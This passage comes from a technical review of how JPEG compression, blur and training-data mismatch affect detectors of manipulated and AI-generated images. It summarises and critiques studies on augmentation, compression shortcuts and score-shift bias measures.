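| 85 | 89.56 | 95.77 |
| 80 | 85.32 | 91.34 |
| 75 | 82.27 | 90.13 |
| 70 | 81.07 | 88.97 |

The nearest uncompressed results at this patch size are 94.30% for MISLnet and 99.02% for TMFNet, though they may cover a different mix of operations. Compared with these results, MISLnet lost about 13 points at QF 70 and TMFNet about 10. Both networks were trained on compressed patches, so a network that had never seen JPEG would probably lose more.

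These methods detect processing, so their accuracy does not measure how well they recognize fakes. Niu and colleagues also ran TMFNet on 10,000 face-swapped images and reported 99.89% accuracy, but the task was to identify which filters had been applied, and the set contained no unswapped faces.

### The virtual-background study

In *Real or Virtual*, Nowroozi, Mekdad and colleagues (2022) tested a manipulation detector on images that had been smoothed and then JPEG-compressed. The detector decides whether the background in a video call is the real room or an image inserted by the software. The researchers recorded Zoom calls on a MacBook Pro and split the videos into frames of 1280 by 720 pixels.

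The detector is a small neural network that classifies each frame using six tables together, each with 256 by 256 entries computed from the pixels. Three of the tables each cover one colour channel, and the entry in row x and column y counts how often a pixel of value x has a diagonal neighbour of value y. The other three each cover a pair of channels. In the red-green table, for example, that entry counts how often a pixel has a red value of x and a green value of y. The researchers expect real and inserted backgrounds to differ in how their colours relate to each other.

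The detector was 99.80% accurate on unprocessed frames and 100% accurate after median filtering with 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 windows. After average blur with the same window sizes, its accuracy was 100%, 99.18% and 99.32%, respectively. Nowroozi and colleagues attribute this stability to the filters mainly altering the relations between neighbouring pixels and having little effect on those between colour channels. This explanation fits the detector's design, but they did not test the two kinds of table separately.

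Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 grey levels lowered accuracy to 88.40%, and noise with a standard deviation of 2 lowered it to 71.60%. Accuracy did not fall after median filtering, perhaps because the filter reduces noise.

In a separate test, the researchers applied a 3×3 median filter and then saved the frames as JPEGs. The table combines both sets of results, in per cent.

| | No JPEG | QF 95 | QF 90 | QF 85 | QF 80 |
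|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 99.80 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 3×3 median | 100 | 97.90 | 94.50 | 94.20 | 94.20 |

The drop of 2 to 6 points when JPEG follows a median filter can't be attributed to JPEG alone, because the detector appears to have changed between the two tests. The "No JPEG" figures seem to come from what Nowroozi and colleagues call the unaware detector, which they trained only on unprocessed frames. The JPEG figures come from the aware detector, which they retrained on examples of an attack. In the attack they describe in most detail, the caller uses a picture of the actual room as a virtual background, and the aware detector scored 90.25% on test frames of that kind. Some of the difference between 100% and 94.2% could therefore come from the retraining.

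A second problem is that the study reports no result for JPEG without the median filter. The drop could therefore be due entirely to compression, or it could depend on the filter first removing some of the evidence. The study also mentions shrinking frames to 0.8 of their size before compression, but it reports only one row of figures, so it is unclear how the resized frames contributed to the results.

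The sample is also small, with a reported 500 test frames per class for each operation. With 1,000 frames in total, the difference between 94.5% and 94.2% is three frames, so the levelling off below QF 90 could be chance. Frames from the same call also resemble each other, which makes the effective sample even smaller. Some figures elsewhere in the study, such as 99.18%, cannot come from exactly 1,000 frames, so the actual test sizes are uncertain.

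Even the "No JPEG" results come from compressed video, because Zoom had already stored the calls as MPEG-4. The source of the video affected accuracy more than the filter and JPEG together. On calls recorded with Microsoft Teams, the aware detector's accuracy was only 63.75%, which the researchers attribute to lower video quality and more noise.

### Separating the two effects with four cells

A test can separate the effect of the filter from that of JPEG by running one detector, with fixed weights and threshold, on the same images in four conditions: with neither operation, with the filter only, with JPEG only, and with the filter followed by JPEG. The source images may already be compressed, so "neither" means only that the tester has not added either operation.

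The averaged checkerboard shows why all four cases are necessary. With neither operation, F(7, 7) is 13.1. The 3×3 average alone reduces it to 1.46, which could still add up to a detectable signal over thousands of blocks. JPEG at QF 90 alone changes it to 20, which is distorted but plainly present. The average followed by JPEG at QF 90 reduces it to zero. Only the combination removes the trace, so testing each operation separately would miss the loss.

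In terms of accuracy, the extra loss from combining the operations is:

extra loss = A(filter) + A(JPEG) − A(neither) − A(both)

Suppose a detector's accuracy is 98% without filtering or JPEG compression, 95% with filtering alone, 94% with JPEG alone and 80% with both. Separately, the two operations lower accuracy by 3 and 4 points, so if their effects added up, accuracy with both would be 91%. The actual accuracy is 11 points lower than that.

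The result can also be negative. Suppose a detector scores 98% with neither step, 80% after filtering, 88% after JPEG and 79% after both. Subtracting the separate losses of 18 and 10 points from 98% gives 70%, which is 9 points below the actual score. This would happen if the filter had already removed most of the evidence that JPEG would destroy. For example, Gaussian blur with σ = 1 leaves so little of the checkerboard that JPEG has almost nothing left to remove.

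Accuracy can understate the effect of JPEG compression when it is near chance or near 100%. A detector with 60% accuracy after filtering alone is already close to chance, so adding JPEG can lower its accuracy only a little, however much evidence the compression destroys. When accuracy is close to 100%, the detector's output scores may have dropped a lot without crossing the decision threshold.

Nowroozi and colleagues used three median window sizes and four quality factors. A complete grid, including the conditions without a filter or without JPEG, would have 20 cells, but they reported eight. When it isn't feasible to test every combination, one moderate filter at every quality factor, with a matching unfiltered row, would be more informative than several filters without an unfiltered row.

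### Blur tests from 2026

Two detectors published in 2026 come with results for blur and for JPEG, though in separate tests.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced PE-SMP in *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*. It extracts each image's features with a large pretrained vision model whose weights stay fixed, then compares them with learned reference points for real and fake images of similar content. They trained it on one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, without blurred or recompressed copies, and tested it on GenImage.

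PE-SMP's balanced accuracy was 98.62% on the images as supplied. It fell to 85.9% under the strongest Gaussian blur in a test of σ from 1 to 4 pixels. In a separate test of JPEG compression at quality factors from 95 down to 50, it was 93.2% at QF 50. The best of the six competing detectors scored 73.7% at σ = 4 and 70.8% at QF 50.

The difference between blur and JPEG would be expected if the useful cues are mainly at low and middle frequencies, as Cozzolino and colleagues found for a similar type of detector. For a wave that repeats every eight pixels, Gaussian blur with σ = 1 keeps about 73% of its strength, σ = 2 keeps 29%, and σ = 4 keeps less than 1%. JPEG at QF 50 divides the brightness coefficient for such a wave by 10 if it is horizontal or 14 if it is vertical, then rounds the result, so a coefficient of 7 or more survives in either direction. Strong blur therefore removes even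 pronounced patterns at this scale, while JPEG removes only faint ones. Guo and colleagues did not measure which frequencies PE-SMP uses, so this explanation remains untested for their detector.

Their results also show how much robustness depends on training data. OmniAID, the best competitor at QF 50, scored about 23 points lower there than the 94.03% it had scored on the images as supplied. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, where OmniAID had trained on images from Qwen-Image, it lost almost nothing at QF 50, though it started from a much lower score.

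The other detector, PRL, comes from *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). PRL trains on photographs in which some patches come from a copy rebuilt by an image generator. It learns from how its score for each patch changes when the mixture of real and rebuilt patches changes.

GenImage stores its real photographs as JPEGs and its fakes without loss, so PRL's evaluation first compressed the fakes as JPEGs at QF 96 to keep detectors from using the file format as a clue. On this version of the benchmark, PRL's balanced accuracy was 96.83%, and it stayed above 90% with Gaussian blur up to σ = 1.5 or JPEG compression down to QF 80. At σ = 2, PRL was within 1.6% of DDA, which also trains on matched pairs of real and rebuilt images, while a third detector, GAPL, lost 15%. At quality factors below 80, PRL was less accurate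 than both.

In the blur test, the fakes were JPEG-compressed before they were blurred, so the results do not show the effect of compressing them again after the blur.

The PE-SMP and PRL figures are not directly comparable, even at the same σ, because only PRL was trained on images with random blur and JPEG compression. Guo and colleagues also appear to have tested on GenImage in its original file formats, in which real and fake images have different compression histories.

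A σ in pixels is also hard to interpret without the image size. PRL's preprocessing crops most images to 336 by 336 pixels, but shrinks an image to that size if both its sides are longer than 1,024 pixels. Shrinking a square image 1,344 pixels wide reduces a blur of σ = 2 to about σ = 0.5, while cropping a smaller image leaves the blur unchanged. A result such as "robust up to σ = 1.5" may therefore not hold for images of another size.

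Each 2026 study therefore tests three of the four combinations, omitting blur followed by JPEG. Nowroozi and colleagues did test that combination but left out JPEG alone. Some benchmarks mix blur and compression in long random chains of distortions, which makes it hard to tell which step, or which pair of steps, caused a detector to fail. PRL may have trained on images with both blur and JPEG, since its random training distortions include both, but its published tests apply only one at a time.

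## Training and test images with different quality factors

A detector can fail on compressed images because compression has removed the traces of manipulation, or because the traces survive in a form that was missing from the training images. Better training can fix only the second problem.

At QF 90 the ±2 checkerboard survives in a distorted form, which a detector could learn from training images saved at that quality. At QF 85 flat blocks lose it entirely. If two images are identical after compression, any detector gives them the same score, whatever its training. Whole images rarely become identical, but compression makes them more alike, which lowers the best accuracy any detector could reach.

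A tester can estimate how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the compression mismatch, and how much from information that compression removed, by training another copy of the detector on images compressed like the test images. Any accuracy this recovers had been lost to the mismatch. The remaining loss is an upper bound on the loss from removed information, since a better network or more training data might recover more accuracy.

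*The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) trained a network from scratch for each generator at each quality factor (75, 50, 25 and 5), compressing real and generated images identically. As a control, it trained the same network to separate two random halves of the real images. These halves do not differ systematically, so a score clearly above chance would reveal a fault in the method. The network has only 134,057 weights, so traces of generation could remain even if it failed to find them.

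### A train-by-test table

Goebel, Mohammed and colleagues (2020), in *Detection, Attribution and Localization of GAN Generated Images*, trained one detector per compression setting and tested each at every setting. The fakes came from five GANs (generative adversarial networks, then the leading type of image generator). The detectors count how often pairs of pixel values occur side by side, as the virtual-background detector does. They record these counts in 12 tables per image, one for each combination of colour channel (three) and direction (four), and feed the tables to a standard image network. The results below are accuracies on patches of 128 by 128 pixels.

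| Test images | Trained at QF 75 | Trained at QF 85 | Trained at QF 90 | Trained without JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QF 75 | 0.774 | 0.745 | 0.710 | 0.661 |
| QF 85 | 0.821 | 0.859 | 0.836 | 0.721 |
| QF 90 | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.765 |
| No JPEG | 0.920 | 0.939 | 0.942 | 0.970 |

The detector trained without JPEG lost 31 points at QF 75, from 0.970 to 0.661. Training at QF 75 recovered 11 of those points, a little over a third. At QF 85 and QF 90, matched training recovered more than half of the loss. This fits the idea that heavier compression removes more of the trace itself.

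About 61% of the images in the test split are real, so a detector that labels every image real would score about 0.61. One of the networks that Goebel and colleagues tried on uncompressed images scored almost exactly that. If the JPEG tests used the same mix, the mismatched detector's score of 0.661 was only about 5 percentage points better than labeling every image real.

Detectors trained on heavily compressed images also work fairly well on lightly compressed ones. The detector trained at QF 75 scored 0.920 on uncompressed images, compared with 0.774 at its own quality factor. That was 5 points below the detector trained on uncompressed images. Evidence that survives coarse rounding is usually present in cleaner images too, whereas a detector trained on clean images may depend on detail that coarse rounding removes.

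Training on a mixture did not help in this case. A detector trained and tested on an equal mix of the four settings scored 0.834, while the detector trained only at QF 85 averaged 0.853 over the same settings. This is weak evidence against mixing because the training runs may have differed in length.

A mismatch can also affect a benchmark that adds no compression of its own. In *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), NPR was trained on uncompressed fakes from one GAN. It scored about 83% on three recent generators with lossless PNG images, but 49% to 50% on all four generators with JPEG images. The two groups came from different collections, so the file format may not be the only cause. NPR may also have learned to associate JPEG traces with real photographs.

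### Camera models and ordinary photographs

Mandelli and colleagues asked whether this sensitivity is specific to forensics. They trained four networks on each of four tasks. Two tasks were forensic, identifying which of 28 camera models took a photograph and distinguishing photographs from images generated by CycleGAN. The other two were ordinary image recognition, with 16 categories from ImageNet and 20 from LSUN. They trained on either the images as supplied or a set in which half the images were compressed at QF 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 99, and tested every network at each of those quality factors.

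In the most extreme case, adding QF 50 images to the training set raised camera-model accuracy from under 0.2 to over 0.85. The evidence must have survived compression for retraining to help this much. The patches were 512 by 512 pixels, 16 times the area of those used by Goebel and colleagues, so weak traces could accumulate over more pixels.

Training at QF 99 was almost the same as training without added compression, and it worked well only when the test images were also at QF 99. As the training quality factor fell, accuracy varied less across the test settings. Accuracy on the recognition tasks hardly changed, since objects remain recognizable after compression.

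### Alignment with the block grid

Mandelli and colleagues also tested the position of the JPEG grid. They saved every image at QF 100, which leaves the grid but causes very little loss. They then cut patches starting either at the corner of an 8 by 8 block or at a random position. For camera identification, all four networks scored above 0.88 in three of the four combinations of training and test crops. In the fourth, with training on aligned crops and testing on random ones, none scored above 0.71. CycleGAN detection also got worse in this combination but not in the others, and the recognition tasks showed no consistent effect.

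Compression had removed almost nothing here, so the drop came almost entirely from testing on a form of image the network had not seen in training. A network trained on aligned crops can learn patterns tied to fixed positions, such as a block border after every eighth column from the left edge. Random crops seldom have that alignment. Networks trained on random crops also worked on aligned patches because their training data included every alignment.

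This fault is easy to introduce by accident. Many pipelines test on the central 224 by 224 pixels of an image. In a square image 256, 512 or 1,024 pixels wide, this crop starts at pixel 16, 144 or 400, all multiples of 8, so it is aligned with the grid of a JPEG saved at that size. Copies that people have cropped and posted online usually are not aligned this way.

### Random JPEG and blur during training

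The usual remedy for mismatch is augmentation, which randomly changes training images so that the detector learns from many versions. Barni, Costanzo and colleagues (2018), in *CNN-Based Detection of Generic Contrast Adjustment with JPEG Post-Processing*, used it to train a detector of contrast changes. Their network at first had an AUC of 99.8 out of 100 on uncompressed images, but only 56 on JPEGs. They then continued its training on patches saved at random quality factors from 90 to 100. The table gives the AUC after this further training. Gamma correction brightens or darkens the midtones, and histogram stretching spreads the brightness values over a wider range.

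| Adjustment | No JPEG | QF 95 | QF 90 | QF 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive histogram equalisation | 100 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| Histogram stretching, 5% | 99.5 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 90.3 |
| Gamma correction, 1.5 | 98.8 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Gamma correction, 0.7 | 99.1 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 78.0 |

The gain extended to QF 80, outside the training range, and cost almost nothing on uncompressed images, where the average AUC was 99.6.

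Traces of gamma correction survived JPEG compression, even though the general network had weak results on it. When Barni and colleagues trained a network on gamma 1.5 alone, its AUC stayed above 97 at every quality factor from 85 up. The general network had failed to use all of this evidence while also learning the other adjustments. However, the network trained on gamma 1.5 did poorly on gamma values below 1, with an AUC of 78 even at QF 95.

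A tester who knows the quality factor can correct some of the mismatch by adjusting the detector's threshold, without retraining. Barni and colleagues had to set the threshold between 0.56 and 0.71, depending on the quality factor, to keep false alarms at 5%.

The best-known training recipe comes from CNNSpot, a detector that Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues published in 2020. Each training image has a 50% chance of Gaussian blur, with σ drawn uniformly from 0 to 3, and then a separate 50% chance of JPEG compression at a quality factor from 30 to 100. On average, a quarter of the images stay unchanged. The network trains on 720,000 images, half of them generated by ProGAN. The original aim was to recognise images from other generators, so the main results are for test images without added blur or JPEG compression.

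Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, rebuilt CNNSpot from its description. They confirmed that augmentation usually helps with new generators, but its effect varies widely between test sets. In the original results, mean average precision over 11 test sets rose only from 90.1 without augmentation to 90.8 with blur and JPEG. Average precision rose from 67.0 to 98.1 for the generator GauGAN, but fell from 98.2 to 66.3 for a set of face swaps and from 93.6 to 63.9 for SAN, a network that enlarges photographs. SAN's traces probably lie in very fine detail, which blurred training images do not contain. Reducing the probabilities of blur and JPEG to 10% each brought the face-swap score back to 89.0 and the SAN score to 70.5.

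Small differences in code had large effects. Frank and Holz first used a single 50% chance for blur and JPEG together, so half the images got both and half got neither. This version scored 93.7 on the face swaps, while the corrected version scored 73.0. Two further runs of the corrected version gave 72.4 and 76.1, so random variation between runs alone can't explain the gap.

### Why augmentation cannot restore a lost trace

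CNNSpot's JPEG range contains 71 quality factors, and the ±2 checkerboard survives in flat blocks at only 14 of them, QF 87 to 100. Because each image has a 50% chance of JPEG compression, about 40% of the fakes lose the checkerboard in their flat blocks even before blur is counted. Blur with a σ of at least 1 also erases it, and two thirds of the blurred images are blurred that much.

These images are still labelled "fake", so training pushes the network towards other evidence. If another trace survives in them, such as a pattern at lower frequencies, the detector becomes more robust. If none does, the network can only become less certain about images that look alike to it. In either case it may rely less on the checkerboard, even in clean images where it is intact, which would explain why augmentation can lower accuracy on unprocessed fakes.

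The same trade-off appears in methods that use an image's compression history. Comprint, a detector of edited regions, failed on recompressed images when its training set had none. *Training Data Improvement for Image Forgery Detection using Comprint* (2022) recommends adding recompressed images to the training set, which slightly lowers performance on images that have not been recompressed.

Recent studies often train and test on the same kinds of distortion. *SAIDO* (2025) used random JPEG compression and Gaussian noise to train every method in its comparison, which makes the comparison fairer, and then tested at QF 50. It cites CNNSpot's default settings, although those use blur, not noise. *MiraGe* (2025) trained its detector with many random changes, including JPEG, blur, noise, resizing and rotation. The detector averaged 91.9% on low-resolution images, JPEGs at QF 65 and 30, and images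 blurred with σ = 3 and 5. The paper describes these distortions as unseen, but training included the same kinds of change.

*Diversity Matters* (2026) tests further beyond the training settings. Half the training images had blur with σ of 0.5 or 1.0, or JPEG compression at QF 50 or 70. The test images had random blur up to σ = 3 and random quality factors from 30 to 100. Results were best with blur alone, slightly lower with JPEG alone, and lowest with both.

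### Pairs of clean and degraded images

Ordinary augmentation does not require a detector to give the clean and the compressed copy of an image the same score. Paired training adds this requirement. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*, took DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, froze its weights and trained a small classifier on its output. In each training step, the classifier receives a clean copy and a second copy that has a 50% chance of JPEG, blur or downscaling. The loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, has three parts:

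- the classification error on both copies
- the difference between DINOv2's features for the two copies
- the difference between the classifier's predictions for the two copies

The table gives average accuracy in per cent for nine generators.

| Training | Clean | QF 70 | QF 50 | QF 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 86.2 | 56.8 | 53.3 | 52.3 |
| Pairs, full loss | 85.3 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 69.5 |

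The gain is large, with a loss of 0.9 points on clean images, but the two consistency terms may contribute little to it. Because DINOv2 is frozen, training can't change the difference between its features, so the feature term has no effect on the classifier. The version with only this term therefore amounts to plain training on clean and degraded copies. It averaged 70.7% over the three JPEG settings, against 54.1% without pairs, so plain training on both copies accounts for nearly all of the gain.

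The version with only the prediction term reached 72.9%, and the version with both terms reached 71.1%. These two versions should be equivalent, so the 1.8-point gap is probably due to chance. The prediction term's apparent advantage over plain augmentation is similarly small. The degraded training copies also included QF 30, 50 and 70, the same settings used in the test.

*DINO-Detect* (2025) targets motion blur and also keeps its DINOv3 model frozen, but it adds a small trainable network between DINOv3 and the classifier, so a feature term can have an effect. Training pulls this network's outputs for the sharp and blurred copies together and uses the scores for the sharp copy to guide those for the blurred one.

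### Quality factors do not cover every JPEG

Augmentation with random quality factors normally uses libjpeg's quantization tables, but cameras and programs often have their own. In *DocQT*, Ronfleux-Corail, Bernard and colleagues (2026) found 859 different brightness tables in 13,455 images from the French insurer MAIF. The public document sets whose tables they counted each had between one and six. They also cite an older finding that quality 80% in Adobe Photoshop corresponds to about QF 91 in libjpeg.

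Two networks, FFDN and Mesorch, were each trained twice to mark edited regions in documents, once with random libjpeg quality factors from 30 to 100 and once with the insurer's quantisation tables. FFDN takes the quantisation table as an input, while Mesorch does not. The results table gives pixel-level F1 on DocTamper, a large set of edited documents.

| Network | Training tables | Not recompressed | Recompressed, QF 30–100 | Recompressed, insurer's tables |
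|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFDN | QF 30–100 | 0.927 | 0.633 | 0.708 |
| FFDN | Insurer's | 0.954 | 0.647 | 0.853 |
| Mesorch | QF 30–100 | 0.751 | 0.676 | 0.703 |
| Mesorch | Insurer's | 0.818 | 0.578 | 0.704 |

Matching the training and test quantization tables raised FFDN's F1 by 0.145 on documents saved with the insurer's tables but did not help Mesorch. A network that takes the table as input can learn how each table affects the coefficients, but it is also more vulnerable to tables missing from its training. Even when trained and tested on the same range, QF 30 to 100, FFDN scored only 0.633, compared with 0.927 without recompression, presumably because recompression overwrote much of the compression history it relies on.

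On unaltered insurance documents recompressed with the insurer's tables, matched training cut the share of pixels that FFDN wrongly marked from 0.023% to 0.009%. Ronfleux-Corail and colleagues report a nearly tenfold reduction, but they compare different test conditions. Under the same conditions, the reduction is about 2.7-fold. The training and test tables also came from the same collection, so the experiment does not test FFDN on tables from another organisation.

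Training and test images can also differ in colour sampling. *AIGI-26* (2026) saved test images at QF 90, 70 and 50 but kept every colour value, whereas libjpeg discards three quarters of them by default. A detector trained on default JPEGs would therefore face a different kind of compression in this test, even at the same quality factor.

### Pretrained features as a substitute

A pretrained model may make some augmentation unnecessary. Cozzolino and colleagues trained their DINOv3 classifier without augmentation, and it stayed fairly stable down to QF 55. But Yang and colleagues' frozen DINOv2 classifier, trained without degraded copies, was close to chance at QF 70, so frozen pretrained features are not robust in general.

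The two detectors differ in several ways that could explain this. The DINOv3 model is about 80 times larger. Cozzolino and colleagues also shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, while Yang and colleagues used 504 by 504 crops. Shrinking an image from 1,024 pixels wide to 224 leaves each JPEG block less than two pixels across, which averages out much of the compression error along with the finest traces. Neither study tested separately how image size affects robustness.

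*Simplicity Prevails* (2026) reports that when the same simple kind of classifier was trained on several pretrained models, its robustness to JPEG compression and blur depended on which pretrained model it used. With a blur of σ = 2, accuracy fell to 77.8% for PE, while DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2 were more robust.

Even the DINOv3 classifier missed many more fakes on harder images. On the three versions of the RRDataset test collection, it detected 93%, 65% and 71% of the AI-generated images and correctly labeled at least 95% of the real ones in each version. NPR detected 75%, 8% and 0.2% of the AI-generated images. Almost all the added errors are missed fakes, as expected if degradation weakens the evidence of generation and the detector labels an image real when it finds no such evidence.

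Pretrained features also help to locate edits, but compression still lowers scores. When Yu and colleagues recompressed CASIA v1, a set of spliced and copy-move images, at QF 50, the score of their DINOv3 model fell by 11.1%, to 0.806. They suspect that recompression partly disrupts the breaks in the block grid around each edit. If so, more training on recompressed images could only teach the model to use what remains of those breaks.

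## Detectors that learn compression history instead of manipulation

A detector can fail on compressed images even when the traces of manipulation survive, because it learned in training to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph. Many training sets store photographs as JPEGs and generated images as lossless PNGs, so a network can score well just by recognising JPEG. A detector that relies on such a difference in compression history is using a compression shortcut.

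A network can easily detect compression differences that people can't see. At QF 96 the quantization step for F(7, 7) is 8, so in a photograph saved at that quality this coefficient is close to a multiple of 8 in every block. In an uncompressed generated image, it can take any value. Over thousands of blocks, this difference can be a much stronger signal than the faint patterns that generators leave.

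### Photographs as JPEG, fakes as PNG

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared six datasets of real and AI-generated images and found this imbalance in all of them. In GenImage, the photographs come from ImageNet, where most files have a JPEG quality factor of 96, and the fakes are uncompressed. In CNNSpot's dataset, most photographs are JPEGs that were shrunk and saved as PNGs, so the file format doesn't show their earlier compression.

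The problem is older than AI-generated images. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) traces it to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that the edited and untouched images in a dataset for detecting edited photographs had different JPEG quality factors.

If a detector relies on compression history, its score on a test set with the same compression imbalance as the training set overstates how well it detects manipulation. On other data, it tends to miss compressed fakes and flag uncompressed photographs.

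### A control with real faces

Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, separately on each of GenImage's eight generators and tested every version on all eight. When they saved the test images at QF 95, average accuracy was 53.91%, barely better than guessing. Precision stayed close to one and recall dropped sharply, because the detectors still rarely flagged photographs but labelled most compressed fakes as real.

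This result could mean that JPEG compression destroyed the traces of generation, or that the networks learned to associate JPEG compression with real images. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers took photographs of faces from FFHQ, a collection stored as PNGs, and saved them as JPEGs at lower and lower quality. The table gives the share of these photographs that the detector trained on Midjourney images correctly labelled real.

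| Saved as | Real faces labelled real (%) |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45 |
| QF 95 | 94.84 |
| QF 90 | 98.93 |
| QF 80 | 99.95 |
| QF 60 | 100.0 |

Compression itself pushed the detector towards "real". Real photographs contain no generator traces for JPEG to destroy, and the faces were 1,024 by 1,024 pixels throughout, so neither lost traces nor a change in image size can explain the improvement.

The control does not show which effect of compression the network responds to. It could detect patterns that JPEG adds, such as block edges, or it could treat fine detail as a sign of a fake, because compression had removed some detail from the photographs in its training set. Either response would come from the same imbalance.

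Grommelt and colleagues then removed the imbalance from the training set. They kept only the photographs with a quality factor of 96 and saved an equal number of fakes at the same setting. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all pairs of training and test generators.

| Test images saved at | Trained on GenImage as supplied | Trained on QF 96 images only |
|---|---|---|
| QF 95 | 53.91 | 67.17 |
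| QF 80 | 50.62 | 59.37 |
| QF 60 | 50.58 | 55.07 |

The gain shrinks as compression gets heavier. This would be expected if equal compression in training removes the shortcut but cannot restore traces that JPEG has erased.

The study's best-known result is a gain of more than 11 percentage points in accuracy on images from generators not used in training. ResNet50 rose from 71.68% to 82.74%, and Swin-T, a newer type of network, from 74.09% to 85.83%, with about 75,000 training images instead of 320,000. Compression accounts for only part of the gain, because the researchers had also matched the sizes of the photographs and fakes and balanced their subjects. Equalising compression alone had improved accuracy on other generators only marginally. The gain also comes from detectors trained on only three generators, all of which produce images of 512 by 512 pixels.

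### Bias and lack of robustness

*BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) gives a general way to measure what the face experiment showed. It distinguishes two faults that an ordinary compression test can confuse. A detector lacks robustness if compression makes its results worse, for example by destroying traces. A detector is biased if compression systematically moves its scores towards one class. Aligning the training data can usually prevent bias, but enough loss of detail can make detection impossible for any detector.

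Their method compares the scores of the same image before and after a change such as JPEG compression. Let C(x) be the detector's score for image x, from 0 (real) to 1 (fake), and let Tₗ(x) be the image after the change at level l, for instance a quality factor of 80. The score shift is:

Δₗ(x) = C(Tₗ(x)) − C(x)

A negative shift means that the change made the image look more real to the detector. The mean score shift over a set of images X is:

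MSSₗ(X) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Δₗ(x)

The aggregated transformation sensitivity (ATS) for one class is the average of this mean over all the levels tested, L:

ATS(X) = (1/|L|) Σₗ MSSₗ(X)

The overall ATS combines the real images, X_R, and the fakes, X_F:

ATS(X_R, X_F) = (1/|L|) Σₗ |MSSₗ(X_R) + MSSₗ(X_F)|

It runs from 0 to 2. The absolute value stops a shift towards "real" at one quality factor from cancelling a shift towards "fake" at another.

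If compression only makes a detector less certain, the mean scores for both classes move towards 0.5, so their shifts have opposite signs and cancel, but they do not cancel if the detector is biased. The invented mean scores below illustrate this at a single quality factor.

| Case | Real images | Fakes | Shifts | Size of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence fades | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.9 to 0.7 | +0.2 and −0.2 | 0 |
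| Compression shortcut | 0.6 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 0.4 | −0.5 and −0.5 | 1.0 |
| No trace found means "real" | 0.1 to 0.1 | 0.9 to 0.3 | 0 and −0.6 | 0.6 |

The last case shows a weakness of the overall ATS, which is high for a detector that looks only for traces of generation and labels an image real when it finds none, even if the detector uses no compression shortcut. The shift for real images is more informative because, as in the face experiment, a large drop in the scores of real photographs cannot come from the loss of generation traces.

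### Three detectors trained on different mixtures

To test the measure, Ricker and colleagues built three detectors with known training histories. Each was a single trainable layer on top of a frozen CLIP model, trained on 800 real photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX. For the first detector, they applied random JPEG compression to both classes. For the second, they compressed only the photographs, at QF 80, and for the third, only the fakes, also at QF 80.

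| Training images | ATS, real images | ATS, fakes | Overall ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes with random JPEG | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Only photographs compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Only fakes compressed | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

Compression moved predictions for both classes towards "real" in one unbalanced detector and towards "fake" in the other. A detector that uses frozen pretrained features can therefore learn a compression shortcut too. The training set had only 1,600 images.

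The usual robustness test saves real and fake images at the same quality factor and compares accuracy. The two unbalanced detectors performed similarly on that test, despite their opposite rules. Their differences appeared when Ricker and colleagues varied the quality factors of the real and fake images separately. The balanced detector's accuracy stayed high for all combinations, while the accuracy of the other two varied strongly.

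The first detector had both balance and random compression, so the experiment does not show which did more to protect it. A fourth detector, trained on photographs and fakes all saved at QF 80, would have separated their effects.

### Six published detectors

Ricker and colleagues then measured six published detectors at quality factors from 100 to 10. They used 1,000 photographs that had never been compressed and fakes generated from descriptions of these photographs. They excluded Adobe Firefly's images because the PNG files contained images that had previously been JPEGs.

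| Detector | What it uses | ATS, real images | ATS, fakes | Overall ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Frequency analysis and CLIP features | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |
| SPAI | A model of the frequencies in real images | 0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| DRCT | CLIP features, trained on rebuilt images | 0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| UniFD | CLIP features | 0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| RINE | Features from CLIP's middle layers | 0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
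| B-Free | DINOv2, trained on matched images | 0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |

AIDE's values are almost the same as those of the detector that Ricker and colleagues trained on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes. AIDE's scores dropped by 0.547 on average, and no score can fall below 0, so its average score for the uncompressed photographs was at least 0.547, on the fake side of the usual threshold. AIDE's designers trained it on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, one of the GenImage combinations with unequal compression. Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE's use of frequency information also contributes, since JPEG changes high frequencies most.

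A standard performance test would not have revealed this fault. Averaged over all quality factors, AIDE's AUC and accuracy were higher on the compressed images than on the originals. AUC depends only on how the images are ranked, so it can improve even as all scores shift towards "real". Accuracy can rise because photographs wrongly flagged before now fall below the threshold. In practice, some images are compressed and others are not, so AIDE's verdict would depend largely on the compression.

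Under compression, AIDE's AUC improved on only one of the two pairs of image sets that Ricker and colleagues tried. On the other pair, the AUC fell, but the scores still drifted towards "real". Some photographs in that pair may already have been compressed.

UniFD had a low ATS but separated real images from fakes poorly, so a low ATS does not make a detector useful. ATS is also unsuitable for differences in subject matter, because it needs versions of the same image with and without the suspected cue. It does not require a large test set, since 500 images per generator gave results close to those with 1,000, but values were noticeably less stable with 50 or 100.

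### Equal recompression

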